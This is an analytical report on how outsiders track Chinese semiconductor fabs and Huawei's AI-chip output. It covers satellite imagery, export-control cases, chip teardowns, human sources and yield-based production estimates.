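Three factories in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen, are the best-known fab sites in commercial satellite imagery. The Financial Times published the pictures, taken by Planet Labs, at the start of May 2025. According to Asia Business Daily, the newspaper compared images from 2022 and April 2025. They show that construction began in 2022 and moved quickly. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China* quotes the newspaper as saying that all three plants have the same distinctive style. TecnoAndroid reports that two of them were completed in 2024.

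The images did not show who ran the plants or what they would make. The Financial Times, whose reporters also visited the area, learned from people familiar with the project that Huawei operated one site and intended to make 7 nm phone and Ascend AI processors there. The other two belong to SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking tools, and SwaySure, which makes memory. How far Huawei controls them is still disputed, and TechRadar reported in July 2026 that Huawei denied running memory fabs with SwaySure.

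Accounts of the same report differ on whether Huawei's own plant was working. The heise online article *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* describes it as already in operation. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025) says construction was nearly complete and full operation was at least a year away, because Huawei planned to rely heavily on untested Chinese tools. Asia Business Daily also says the plants were still being tested. The later date is more likely because two of the three accounts support it, but the photographs are compatible with either.

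The SwaySure plant shows that a fab building can be finished well before it has any production capacity. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* reported in August on a forecast by Citrini Research, an investment research firm. SwaySure had completed a fab in Shenzhen, presumably the one at Guanlan, with room for 140,000 wafers a month. Another Chinese company, JHICC, had cleanroom space for 120,000 at Jinjiang and expected the first tools by the end of the year. Citrini forecast no capacity at either plant for 2026, although an estimate based on floor area would have given them a combined 260,000 wafers a month.

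### The bridge between two SMIC fabs

Images can sometimes show a connection that company records obscure. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) published an image of two SMIC fabs joined by an enclosed bridge. They report that an automated overhead track inside the bridge can carry wafers between the buildings, so the two form a continuous cleanroom and in effect a single fab.

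This matters because American export rules treated the buildings separately. One was working on advanced logic for AI chips and was on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. The other, whose operator said it made only older kinds of chips, could import many tools that the first could not. Patel and colleagues infer that wafers from the advanced line could cross the bridge, be processed on those tools and return.

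The image supports part of this argument. It shows that the buildings are connected, which makes sharing easy, and an inspector would have good reason to ask about the connection. It does not show what the track carries or how often. Chipmakers also build bridges between fabs for ordinary reasons, such as moving wafers to an available machine.

Patel and colleagues found two more pairs of neighbours in satellite images. Pengjin, which was not on the Entity List, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, an advanced logic company that was on it. In Shenzhen, a new Pensun fab stood next to one of SMIC's. The evidence of sharing is weaker in these cases because it shows only that the sites are close together. But Patel and colleagues point out that a buyer can have tools delivered to a warehouse and move them to any fab later, in which case the distance between buildings hardly matters.

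### Imagery of fabs in 2026

Analysts have also begun to use satellite images to check chipmakers' construction schedules. In August 2026, 张 reported on a broker's study that used Jilin-1, a Chinese commercial satellite fleet. Micron's main structure in Idaho was progressing steadily, builders had poured the first concrete at its New York site, and its plants in Singapore and Japan were growing. This broadly matched what Micron had said. At TSMC's Arizona site, some buildings had reached full height while work on others was still at ground level.

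The broker wanted to know when cleanroom contractors would win more work, and it recommended shares in several of them. Even so, its study shows that outsiders can check announced schedules in North America and Asia without visiting a site. Finding an unannounced fab is a different task, because the analyst doesn't know where to look.

Wang and colleagues followed construction by the Chinese company CXMT to judge whether it might expand faster than planned. In June 2026 they saw no sign that it would, though they think its Shanghai site could eventually have capacity for more than 400,000 wafers a month. Since a fab takes years to build, an outsider who sees no new foundations can be fairly sure that new buildings won't greatly increase output soon. Adding tools to an existing cleanroom could still raise output without any change outside.

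### What images do not show

Satellite images can show that a fab exists and is growing, but not its process node, its yield or what it makes. The node depends on the tools and recipes inside the building, the yield depends on microscopic defects, and the product depends on the patterns that the scanners print.

Taiwan's Hsinchu Science Park shows why a fab's process node is hard to identify from satellite images. The Chinese embassy in Washington posted Jilin-1 satellite pictures of Taiwan that included the park. According to an analyst cited by Tom's Hardware, the park has seven TSMC fabs, a packaging plant and the company's research centre. Fab 20 makes 2 nm chips, while several of the others process smaller wafers for much older kinds of chip. The analyst could tell them apart because TSMC publishes what each fab makes. Power use is also an ambiguous sign of the node. An EUV scanner draws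 more than a megawatt, so the 14 that a large fab might need would add perhaps 15 to 20 MW to its load, but the extra etchers and furnaces in a fab running an older process could draw the same amount.

Yield can't be seen from outside, because a fab that doubles its yield uses the same power and water as before and has the same traffic at its gates.

Nuclear analysts have run into a similar limit. *Deep in China's Mountains, a Nuclear Revival Takes Shape*, a New York Times article from February 2026, quotes Hui Zhang on new images of Chinese weapons plants. Zhang, who with Frank von Hippel published the study that preceded Bernstein's, said nobody could tell from the images how many warheads China had made: "we just see the plant expansion".

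The kind of memory CXMT makes matters directly for AI. Wang and colleagues estimate that HBM took only about 5,000 of the 265,000 wafers a month that CXMT could process at the end of 2025, and will take nearly 30,000 of 350,000 by the end of 2026. Satellite images can show the new buildings behind the rise in total capacity, but not the much faster rise in HBM, because HBM lines look the same from above as other memory lines. Wang and colleagues estimated the HBM figures partly from the documents CXMT filed for its stock-market listing.

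## How intelligence and trade records fill the gaps

Suppliers, customers and employees know much of what satellites miss about a fab. A toolmaker knows which machines it sold and where it sent them, and an engineer on the line knows how many chips work. Outsiders can obtain some of this information, but each source covers a different part of it, and some become available only years later.

| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open | When it arrives |
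|---|---|---|---|
| Tool orders and shipping papers | Which tools a company bought, and when | Where the tools are now and what they make | At once for the seller, often years later for the public |
| Customs statistics | A country's total imports of each kind of tool | The buyer | Weeks to months after shipment |
| Spare parts and consumables | That a line is running | Usually the process node | At once for the seller |
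| Company registries | Legal owners and directors | Who is really in control | Soon after each filing |
| Procurement notices | Tools that a fab plans to buy | Whether they arrived | Often months before installation |
| Job advertisements | The skills a plant needs, and so roughly its stage | Whether the process works | Months before production |
| Teardown of a finished chip | The process, and usually the manufacturer | Yield and volume | Days to weeks after a laboratory gets the chip |
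| Human sources | Purpose, progress and customers | Anything the source doesn't know or misreports | From days to years |
| Signals intelligence | Plans, orders and test results in intercepted messages | Anything people don't send | Possibly at once for a government, rarely for the public |

### Tool orders, customs data and spare parts

A case against Applied Materials, a large American toolmaker, shows how much detail a seller's records can contain. On 12 February 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced that the company would pay $252 million for shipping ion implanters to China without licences. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) lists 54 machines that went to SMIC and its subsidiaries between March 2021 and June 2022, and two more that the company tried to send. It gives the models, a total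 value of about $126 million, and the names of six subsidiaries that received machines. One of them, Semiconductor Manufacturing South China, runs advanced production in Shanghai.

Published trade statistics contain much less detail. Customs offices usually release monthly totals for each kind of goods, and the international tariff code lists machines for making chips separately from machines for making display panels. That helps distinguish the two industries, whose plants look alike from above, but only for a whole country, because the totals don't name buyers. Indirect shipping can also make the totals misleading. Applied Materials had moved part of the implanters' assembly from Massachusetts to South Korea, mistakenly believing that this took them outside American rules. American export figures would probably have counted them as sales to South Korea, while the machines' enclosures went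 to SMIC from Singapore.

Reuters reported in November 2023 that Applied Materials was under criminal investigation for sending equipment to SMIC through South Korea without licences. The full account came only with the order, almost five years after the first shipment. The order shows what SMIC bought but not which node it was for, because fabs use implanters at every node. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites industry sources who say that more than 90% of equipment can sometimes carry over between 14 nm and more advanced nodes. An EUV scanner is one of the few purchases that would show which node a fab was equipping for.

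Total spending can at least indicate how ambitious a buyer is. Patel and colleagues estimated that the fabs linked to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which would make them the world's fourth-largest buyer. The tools in one $20 billion leading-edge fab cost a little over twice that amount, though some of the Huawei-linked fabs were buying tools to make older kinds of chip.

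Tools can also move to another fab after delivery. In March 2025, CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reported that two Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, had bought American tools legally. They had told the sellers they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nm and had no connection with Huawei. They never used some of the tools. According to industry sources, SMIC negotiated a purchase in the last quarter of 2024, and by the end of the next quarter the tools had reached SN2, its 7 nm plant in Shanghai. Huawei's own fab in Dongguan supplied more tools. An analyst with every original shipping record would have placed all these tools at the wrong fab. The transfer became public within months because people in the industry talked about it.

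Spare parts and consumables are better evidence that a line is running, because a fab needs them constantly. Patel and colleagues thought that completely cutting off equipment and servicing could leave China's existing advanced fabs badly handicapped or unable to operate within six months. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, described a 2026 settlement with Coastal PVA Technology, a Californian company that had sold wafer-cleaning brushes to two SMIC companies in Beijing and northern China, partly through distributors. These brushes wear out with use, so a supplier with complete sales figures could follow a plant's activity from month to month, though not the kind of chip it made.

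Export controls reduce this evidence as well as the trade itself. American rules since October 2022 have restricted parts, software updates and maintenance for advanced Chinese fabs. When foreign engineers stop visiting a fab, they no longer see what is inside, and a fab that switches to Chinese suppliers leaves fewer records abroad. A lawyer interviewed by Kharon said that exporters could once require Chinese distributors to name their end users, but that this had become much harder since Beijing told companies to ignore certain American sanctions.

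### Registries, procurement notices and job advertisements

The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, warned in 2023 that Huawei was building fabs under other companies' names, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported that August in *Huawei is Building Secret Network for Chips, Trade Group Reportedly Warns*. The association said Huawei had moved into chip production in 2022 with about $30 billion of state funding. Mobile World Live reported that the network had at least two existing plants and three under construction. ASML, TSMC, Intel and Samsung belong to the association, so its information may well have come from companies that sold to these fabs or competed with them. The competitors also had a commercial reason to want tighter controls.

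Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* listed Pensun, which could make logic chips at 28 and 40 nm, and the memory companies Jinhua (JHICC) and SwaySure. A registry could confirm that these companies existed, which was no secret, but not that Huawei controlled them. To establish control, an analyst has to trace shareholders, directors and addresses through several layers of companies, and may still miss a loan or supply contract that gives Huawei control but that nobody has to file. More than a year after the warning, Patel and colleagues could publish only what they called an incomplete family tree.

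Later evidence partly supports the warning. The Financial Times' sources linked Huawei to a 7 nm plant at Guanlan in 2025, and Pensun's unused tools ended up at SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer. Describing Pensun as a 28 nm company was therefore a poor guide to what its equipment would make. Huawei's role at SwaySure remains disputed.

Procurement notices can give earlier warning. State-backed fabs in China often invite bids for tools in public, and trade analysts count the notices and the winning suppliers. Job advertisements are less precise. A plant advertising for high-purity pipe fitters is probably finishing its cleanroom, and one advertising for yield engineers is probably running wafers. An advertisement for specialists in multiple patterning would point to an advanced DUV process. But an owner who wants to hide a project can ask for bids privately and recruit through personal contacts,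 so a lack of notices or advertisements is weak evidence that nothing is happening.

Employers can still notice recruitment when their staff leave. CSIS cites a Nikkei Asia report that Huawei hired many veterans of ASML, TSMC, Intel and the main American toolmakers for a $1.66 billion research centre in Shanghai. Their former employers could have seen which skills Huawei was hiring for.

### Taking finished chips apart

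A teardown laboratory removes a chip's package, photographs the die and cuts through it. Analysts then use an electron microscope to measure the spacing of the transistors and wires and the size of the memory cells. They compare these measurements with those of chips of known origin to identify the foundry, because each foundry's process has its own combination of dimensions and materials.

The first public evidence that SMIC had reached 7 nm came from a bitcoin mining machine. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* reported that SMIC "appears to have used" 7 nm technology and might be on the way to a true 7 nm process. Mining chips are easier to make than phone processors because they lack dense blocks of memory. Stratfor's *China* (2022) dated production to July 2021 at the latest, but the public did not find out until July 2022.

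Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone showed that SMIC could make a full phone processor with a 7 nm process. The phone went on sale on 29 August 2023, while the American commerce secretary was visiting China. Design & Reuse's *TechInsights Finds SMIC 7nm (N+2) in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* (2023), dated 5 September, describes an analysis done in the previous 24 hours. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* identifies the process as SMIC's second-generation 7 nm.

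The laboratory was quick, but outsiders had to wait for a product they could buy, and SMIC had been working on this process since early 2020 or before, according to CSIS. A teardown can also identify who made a part without showing how it got into the phone. This phone contained memory from SK Hynix, which said it had stopped dealing with Huawei after the American sanctions.

In October 2024 a teardown by TechInsights revealed a die made by TSMC in one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors, although American rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. Reuters' *TSMC told US of chip in Huawei product after TechInsights finding* (2024) reported that TechInsights told TSMC before publishing, and that TSMC then notified the Commerce Department. Fortune (2024) carried an official statement that no shipments had gone to the client involved since 11 October. Huawei said it had not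 produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect. The South China Morning Post later named the client as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer.

The number of dies took longer to establish. That October, Patel and colleagues wrote of thousands of wafers, a volume they thought was low compared with SMIC's. In March 2025, government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies. The next month, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND put the number at nearly 3 million. CSIS calculates that a wafer holds about 80 dies, so 2 million would need at least 25,000 wafers, even if every die worked. Satellite images could not have revealed this production, because TSMC made the wafers in its well-known fabs alongside those for other customers.

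### People and intercepted messages

A teardown could not have exposed China's EUV prototype, because the machine has not made any chips to take apart. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) instead relied on people to describe the machine, housed in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The article's opening, reproduced in OODA Loop's *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*, cites two people with knowledge of the project, who said that former ASML engineers had finished the prototype in early 2025 and that it filled nearly an entire factory floor.

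The project's managers had tried hard to prevent such a leak. Engineers worked under false names, and TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’* reports that nobody outside was supposed to know who they were or what they were building. ASML says it has never sold an EUV scanner to China, so its delivery records would not have revealed the machine. Records of second-hand sales might have hinted at it, because the team used parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025).

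The site's location and purpose were public about nine months before Reuters reported that the team had completed a machine. In CSIS's March 2025 report, Taylor Ogan, an investor based in Shenzhen, described thousands of people working there on EUV lithography, cut off from friends and family. Ogan said anyone could see on Google Earth that the site had appeared where there had been nothing.

Asia Times summarised what Reuters had learned about its performance. The prototype produced EUV light but no working chips. The government wanted it to make chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. The main claims have held up in 2026:

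- In July, Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reported that China had begun producing its own advanced DUV scanners.
- In August, James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, put Chinese lithography at five DUV machines a year, against 130 from ASML, and noted that the EUV prototype had still made no chips.
- In September, Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relayed a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese DUV machine used Zeiss lenses sold only to ASML. Presumably they reached China inside ASML machines or through diversion.
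- On 9 October, WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reported that Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, had confirmed that China was developing EUV.
- A week later, Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, described a light source from a Shanghai start-up that was three to five years from mass production. ASML's production scanners use several hundred watts.

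In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) reached a similar view of how far China still has to go. Yu's statement confirmed the programme ten months after the leak. But a company executive has reasons to sound confident, and a working light source is only one part of a scanner.

Human sources can also contradict each other on important points. In February 2025, two people told the Financial Times that SMIC's yield on Huawei's AI chips had reached about 40%. CSIS's industry sources said it was still 20%. CSIS suggests the higher figure may include chips that work at reduced performance, in which case both groups could have been describing the same wafers.

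Signals intelligence, the interception of communications, might settle such a disagreement by capturing the fab's own test results. Agencies rarely publish what they intercept, because the target would learn which channel to close. CSIS recounts one known case, in which Chinese intelligence services broke into the email accounts of the American commerce secretary and other officials in 2023, apparently to learn about export controls. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, urged US agencies to use intercepts and human sources alongside satellites and supply-chain records to find other countries' large stocks of computing power. Its proposal concerns data centres and chips, but fabs exchange the same kinds of messages with suppliers and customers.

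### The CIA and Soviet chip plants

The United States combined these methods against the Soviet Union. CSIS cites declassified CIA documents as evidence that intelligence agencies were closely involved in enforcing Cold War export controls and did so effectively. It adds that these abilities have since withered.

One of the most valuable sources was Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. In 1981 and 1982 he handed over about 4,000 documents on the Soviet programme to acquire Western technology, including semiconductors. They described what Soviet industry had asked for and what it had received.

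The CIA also studied the chips themselves. In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller describes a 1985 CIA study that found Soviet factories regularly copying Intel and Motorola microprocessors about five years after the originals. This was a solid way to measure the gap because the American chip's launch date was public and the copy was physical evidence. The Soviet industry never caught up, which is consistent with the finding.

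A plant's output would have been much harder to check, because a copied processor shows what a factory can make but not how many it makes or discards. CSIS's favourable verdict also concerns the enforcement of controls, not the accuracy of production estimates. The Soviet case is therefore good evidence that intelligence can establish a rival's level of technology, but weaker evidence that it can estimate how many chips that rival makes.

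### What became public first

| Activity | When it happened | When it became public | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC makes 7 nm mining chips | From July 2021 at the latest | July 2022 | Teardown |
| Fabs linked to Huawei buy and build under other names | From 2022 | August 2023 | Industry association |
| SMIC makes a 7 nm phone chip | On sale 29 August 2023, after more than three years of development | Early September 2023 | Teardown |
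| TSMC makes dies that reach Huawei | Before October 2024 | October 2024 | Teardown |
| SMIC acquires other fabs' tools | Late 2024 to early 2025 | March 2025 | Unnamed industry sources |
| Engineers complete an EUV prototype | Early 2025 | December 2025 | People with knowledge of the project |
| Applied Materials ships implanters to SMIC | March 2021 to June 2022 | November 2023 in outline, February 2026 in full | Press report, then a government order |

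Observers usually discover a fab building before they learn its purpose, and they learn its customers and volumes last. Guanlan fits this order, since construction was visible about three years before reporters learned of the 7 nm plan. But ownership isn't always discovered late. SMIC's ownership of its fabs was public while their 7 nm process was still secret, and at TSMC only the customer was hidden. Huawei's phone is an exception for a different reason, since Huawei revealed the technology itself by selling the phone.

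The table includes only projects that were exposed, so the delays it lists probably understate how long a project can stay hidden.

The dates also show only when the public found out. The Commerce Department knew about the TSMC case a couple of weeks before the press. The gap was much longer for Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that American officials suspected of diverting AI chips. The investigation began in 2024 and agents visited the company in June 2025, but the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) disclosed this only on 16 November, after the case had attracted wide attention.

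Officials may also have known early about SMIC's 7 nm production. They saw much of what SMIC wanted to buy, because between November 2020 and April 2021 they approved 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for companies that wanted to supply it. Industry sources told CSIS that after August 2021 officials rejected nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced fabs. August 2021 was a month after the earliest reported date for 7 nm production and almost a year before the teardown became public. The timing is consistent with officials having learned of the new process, but they may simply have become more cautious.

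Governments can be slow to find out, too. BIS has fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to cover all controlled exports. By the public account, it learned that TSMC's dies were in Huawei's processors after a private laboratory told TSMC and TSMC told the government.

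## How outsiders estimate the number of chips a fab makes

Even an intelligence service that knows where a fab is and who runs it rarely gets a count of the finished chips. It has to calculate one from the fab's capacity, its products and its yield:

AI chips per year = wafer starts per month × 12 × share of wafers for AI chips × dies per wafer × yield × packaging yield

For chips with two logic dies, such as Nvidia's B200 and Huawei's Ascend 910C, the analyst divides the result by two. The supply of HBM and advanced packaging then limits how many chips can be finished, and any extra dies stay in storage.

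### From wafers to chips

The number of dies per wafer is a matter of geometry. A common approximation, where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the die's area, is:

dies per wafer = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's. The second divides the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die, to account for incomplete dies around the edge. The H100's logic die measures 814 mm², so on a 300 mm wafer the first term is 86.8 and the second is 23.4. Subtracting the second from the first leaves about 63 candidate dies. For the 666 mm² die in Huawei's Ascend 910B, the formula gives about 80, which matches CSIS's count.

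Suppose that 60% of the 63 candidates work, or about 38. A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month, all for this chip, makes 120,000 × 38 = 4.6 million good dies a year. But outsiders seldom know the yield or the share of wafers that goes to AI chips, and the answer changes greatly with both:

| Yield | All wafers for AI chips | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 million | 0.8 million | 0.4 million |
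| 40% | 3.0 million | 1.5 million | 0.8 million |
| 60% | 4.6 million | 2.3 million | 1.1 million |
| 80% | 6.0 million | 3.0 million | 1.5 million |

The highest figure is about 15 times the lowest. One percentage point of yield changes the estimate by about 76,000 dies a year, and a 1% error in any one factor changes the 4.6 million by 46,000. Errors in several factors multiply, so an analyst who is 10% too high on each of capacity, AI share, yield and packaging yield ends up 46% too high.

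Analysts can at least check whether a yield figure is plausible for the size of the die. If defects land at random, the share of dies without one is e^(−DS), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and S is the die's area. Epoch AI calculates that a process with a 70% yield on a 137 mm² phone chip would yield only 12% on an 800 mm² die. The same defect rate gives about 18% for the 910B's die, close to the 20% that CSIS's sources reported for SMIC.

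Huawei has since moved to smaller dies. Its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm² each, while the 910C has two of about 665 mm² each. At that defect rate, a wafer gives about 50 good dies of the new size, compared with 14 of the old. An analyst who missed the change would underestimate the fab's output by a factor of more than three.

Companies also differ in what they count as a working die. Nvidia builds spare circuits into its chips and can sell many damaged dies with the faulty parts switched off. When it moved to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020, only about 41.5% of its dies had no defects, according to CSIS, but it could also sell some of the defective ones. Huawei's customers have shown little interest in degraded chips.

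### From revenue to wafers

Outsiders can estimate TSMC's wafer output from the revenue it reports for each node, without guessing at capacity. Epoch AI divides TSMC's 3 nm revenue for the last quarter of 2025, $8.01 billion, by a central price of $20,000 per wafer to get about 400,000 wafers. Its price range of $17,000 to $22,000 gives 364,000 to 471,000 wafers. The world total is less certain because it also depends on TSMC's share of advanced capacity, which Epoch AI puts at 85 to 95%. Combining the extremes of both ranges gives 383,000 to 554,000 wafers worldwide.

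The price is the main weakness, because customers pay different amounts and TSMC does not publish them. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for 3 nm in 2025 are 4 to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's, and Epoch AI suspects that its use of a fixed price explains the gap. The two sets would match if TSMC's average price had been between $20,800 and $22,700. The gap is still small compared with the spread in the table above.

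For AI chips alone, Epoch AI works back from its estimates of each designer's sales:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Here "chips per wafer" means the number of chips that a wafer's dies could supply if all of them worked. At 60 dies per wafer and a 97% packaging yield, a million two-die chips need about 40,000 wafers if 85% of the dies work and 69,000 if half do. An error in the assumed yield therefore changes the estimated number of wafers but not the number of chips, which comes from sales.

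Sales figures exclude chips that a company has made but not yet sold. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, which accounting rules value at the cost of production. To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80% of that value to GPUs and divides the result by the estimated cost of the parts in each chip. It tested this method after American export rules in April 2025 left Nvidia with H20s, chips designed for China, that it could not sell. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of stock, which Epoch AI converted into 600,000 to 700,000 chips, in line with independent reports. The method does not work for Google and Amazon, because outside manufacturers hold their unfinished chips, which never appear in the two companies' accounts.

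Different analysts often reach similar estimates. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and JP Morgan estimates 192,000. Their estimates for Google in 2025 differ more, at 81,000 and 96,000 respectively. Some of the agreement may come from shared inputs. For example, Epoch AI takes packaging capacity partly from the trade site SemiWiki and then compares its results with SemiWiki's.

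### Applying both methods to China

The revenue method barely works for China, because SMIC does not report its 7 nm revenue separately and Huawei does not publish its sales of AI chips. The nearest substitute is the forecast for 2026 in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, the better of that year's two new models. At that price, $12 billion would come from 600,000 chips. If Huawei sells 1.5 million, the average price is $8,000. Cheaper models probably make up much of the total, but without a price list, the revenue is consistent with either number of chips.

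The remaining method is to calculate chip output from wafer capacity. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and describes these figures as conservative. CSIS's sources put SMIC's 7 nm capacity at 20,000 wafers a month before it acquired other fabs' tools, and said the target for the end of 2025 was 50,000.

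Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, offered two sets of assumptions for the other factors in an interview, ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. McGuire used them to show how many wafers Huawei would need to match Nvidia, but they also show what SMIC's 45,000 wafers a month could supply:

| Assumption | Generous | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
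| Share of wafers for Ascend dies | 50% | 25% |
| Die yield | 30% | 10% |
| Packaging yield | 75% | 50% |
| Resulting 910Cs a year, at 80 dies per wafer and two per chip | 2.4 million | 270,000 |

The ninefold gap arises even without disagreement about capacity or memory, and timing widens it. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar nodes. At that pace, wafers that SMIC starts after April become chips the following year, so a fab that is expanding quickly will deliver fewer chips than its current capacity implies.

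The formula can also reveal errors in published figures. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month would produce "millions of Ascend die per month". But that many wafers hold only 1.6 million candidate dies, and most of those would fail at SMIC's reported yield, so they must mean millions a year.

### Rival estimates of Huawei's output

Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department's under secretary for industry and security, gave the lowest figure for 2025 in testimony to Congress that June, as Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported. Bloomberg later heard about Huawei's own plans from people familiar with them, and IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relayed the numbers.

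Independent analysts mostly arrived at higher estimates. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire used the upper end of the public estimates as a median case and doubled it for a high case. The highest figure for 2026 was an internal US government estimate, which officials considered when they decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes a Bloomberg report on that estimate.

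| Source | 2025 | 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, in Bloomberg Law | 200,000 | – | Not public |
| Bloomberg's sources, in IEEE ComSoc | About 300,000 910Cs | 600,000 910Cs | Huawei's production plan |
| McGuire | 400,000, or 800,000 in the high case | 1 million, or 2 million | Upper end of public estimates, then doubled |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM only | Plentiful dies, scarce HBM |
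| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Sum of every source of memory |
| Officials' estimate, quoted by the House Select Committee on China | – | "A few million" 910Cs | Not public |

Some of the estimates seem to disagree only because they count dies rather than chips. IEEE ComSoc also gives a figure of up to 1.6 million dies for 2026, which can be consistent with 600,000 chips. Each 910C contains two dies, so 600,000 of them contain 1.2 million, and if a quarter of the packages fail, as CSIS's sources reported, Huawei needs 1.6 million. The plan may also include dies for other Ascend models.

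McGuire says SemiAnalysis forecast 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but Patel and colleagues give 805,000 for that year in the SemiAnalysis study. McGuire's range is close to their forecast for 2026, so he may have given the wrong year.

### Imported dies and the 2025 figures

The nearly 3 million dies that TSMC made for Huawei's intermediary probably explain most of the gap for 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. If a quarter of the packages failed, those shipments used 2.6 to 3.0 million dies, depending on how many of the 2024 chips were 910Cs. TSMC's dies alone could therefore have supplied nearly all the Ascends shipped in both years.

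Kessler said that Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. This wording could mean that the department counted only chips with dies from SMIC, which would make its figure compatible with 800,000 finished chips from all sources. This is a guess, because Kessler did not say what the figure covered.

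A later teardown supports the idea that imports mattered. The House Select Committee on China notes that TechInsights found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910C, as well as TSMC's dies. But a laboratory examines only a few chips, and Patel and colleagues believe that SMIC was also making large numbers of dies in 2025, more than Huawei had memory for. The number of Ascends on the market is therefore very weak evidence of SMIC's yield, which could have been 20% or 40% without changing the number of chips Huawei finished.

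### Memory and the 2026 figures

The estimates for 2026 differ mainly over memory supply. Patel and colleagues calculate that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs if HBM were unlimited. With a 75% packaging yield, that takes about 13 million good dies. SMIC could supply them if it made 60,000 wafers a month, gave Huawei 58% of them and achieved a 40% yield, which is optimistic but not absurd. But each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, and Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 chips.

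The officials' "few million" estimate doesn't seem to account for this limit. Three million 910Cs would need 24 million memory stacks, nearly twice the 13 million that Chinese companies had bought abroad by 2025.

Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues are closer than their totals suggest. Epoch AI divides its 1.5 million chips by the memory they use:

| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, cheaper memory similar to that in phones | 750,000 |
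| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from stock | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

In this estimate, Chinese HBM is enough for 240,000 chips, almost the same as in the earlier one. The calculations differ because the 950DT uses four stacks of HBM and the 910C uses eight, and because Epoch AI assumes that CXMT sells a quarter of its HBM to other chip designers. The other 1.26 million chips come from sources that Patel and colleagues left out of their 2026 figure. They had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading AI models, but Huawei used it in the 950PR. That chip is designed for processing the user's prompt, a stage of running a model in which memory speed matters less.

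The estimate of Huawei's stored HBM depends heavily on uncertain assumptions. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million foreign stacks. It subtracts the memory in about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, assumes a fifth of packages fail, and finds enough left for 280,000 more 910Cs. If Huawei had received 70% of the stacks, there would be enough for only 150,000. Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips to its estimate because it thinks Huawei used smuggled memory in 2025 and so saved part of its stock. It estimates the smuggling by treating unusual jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue as illegal sales, and calls the result highly speculative.

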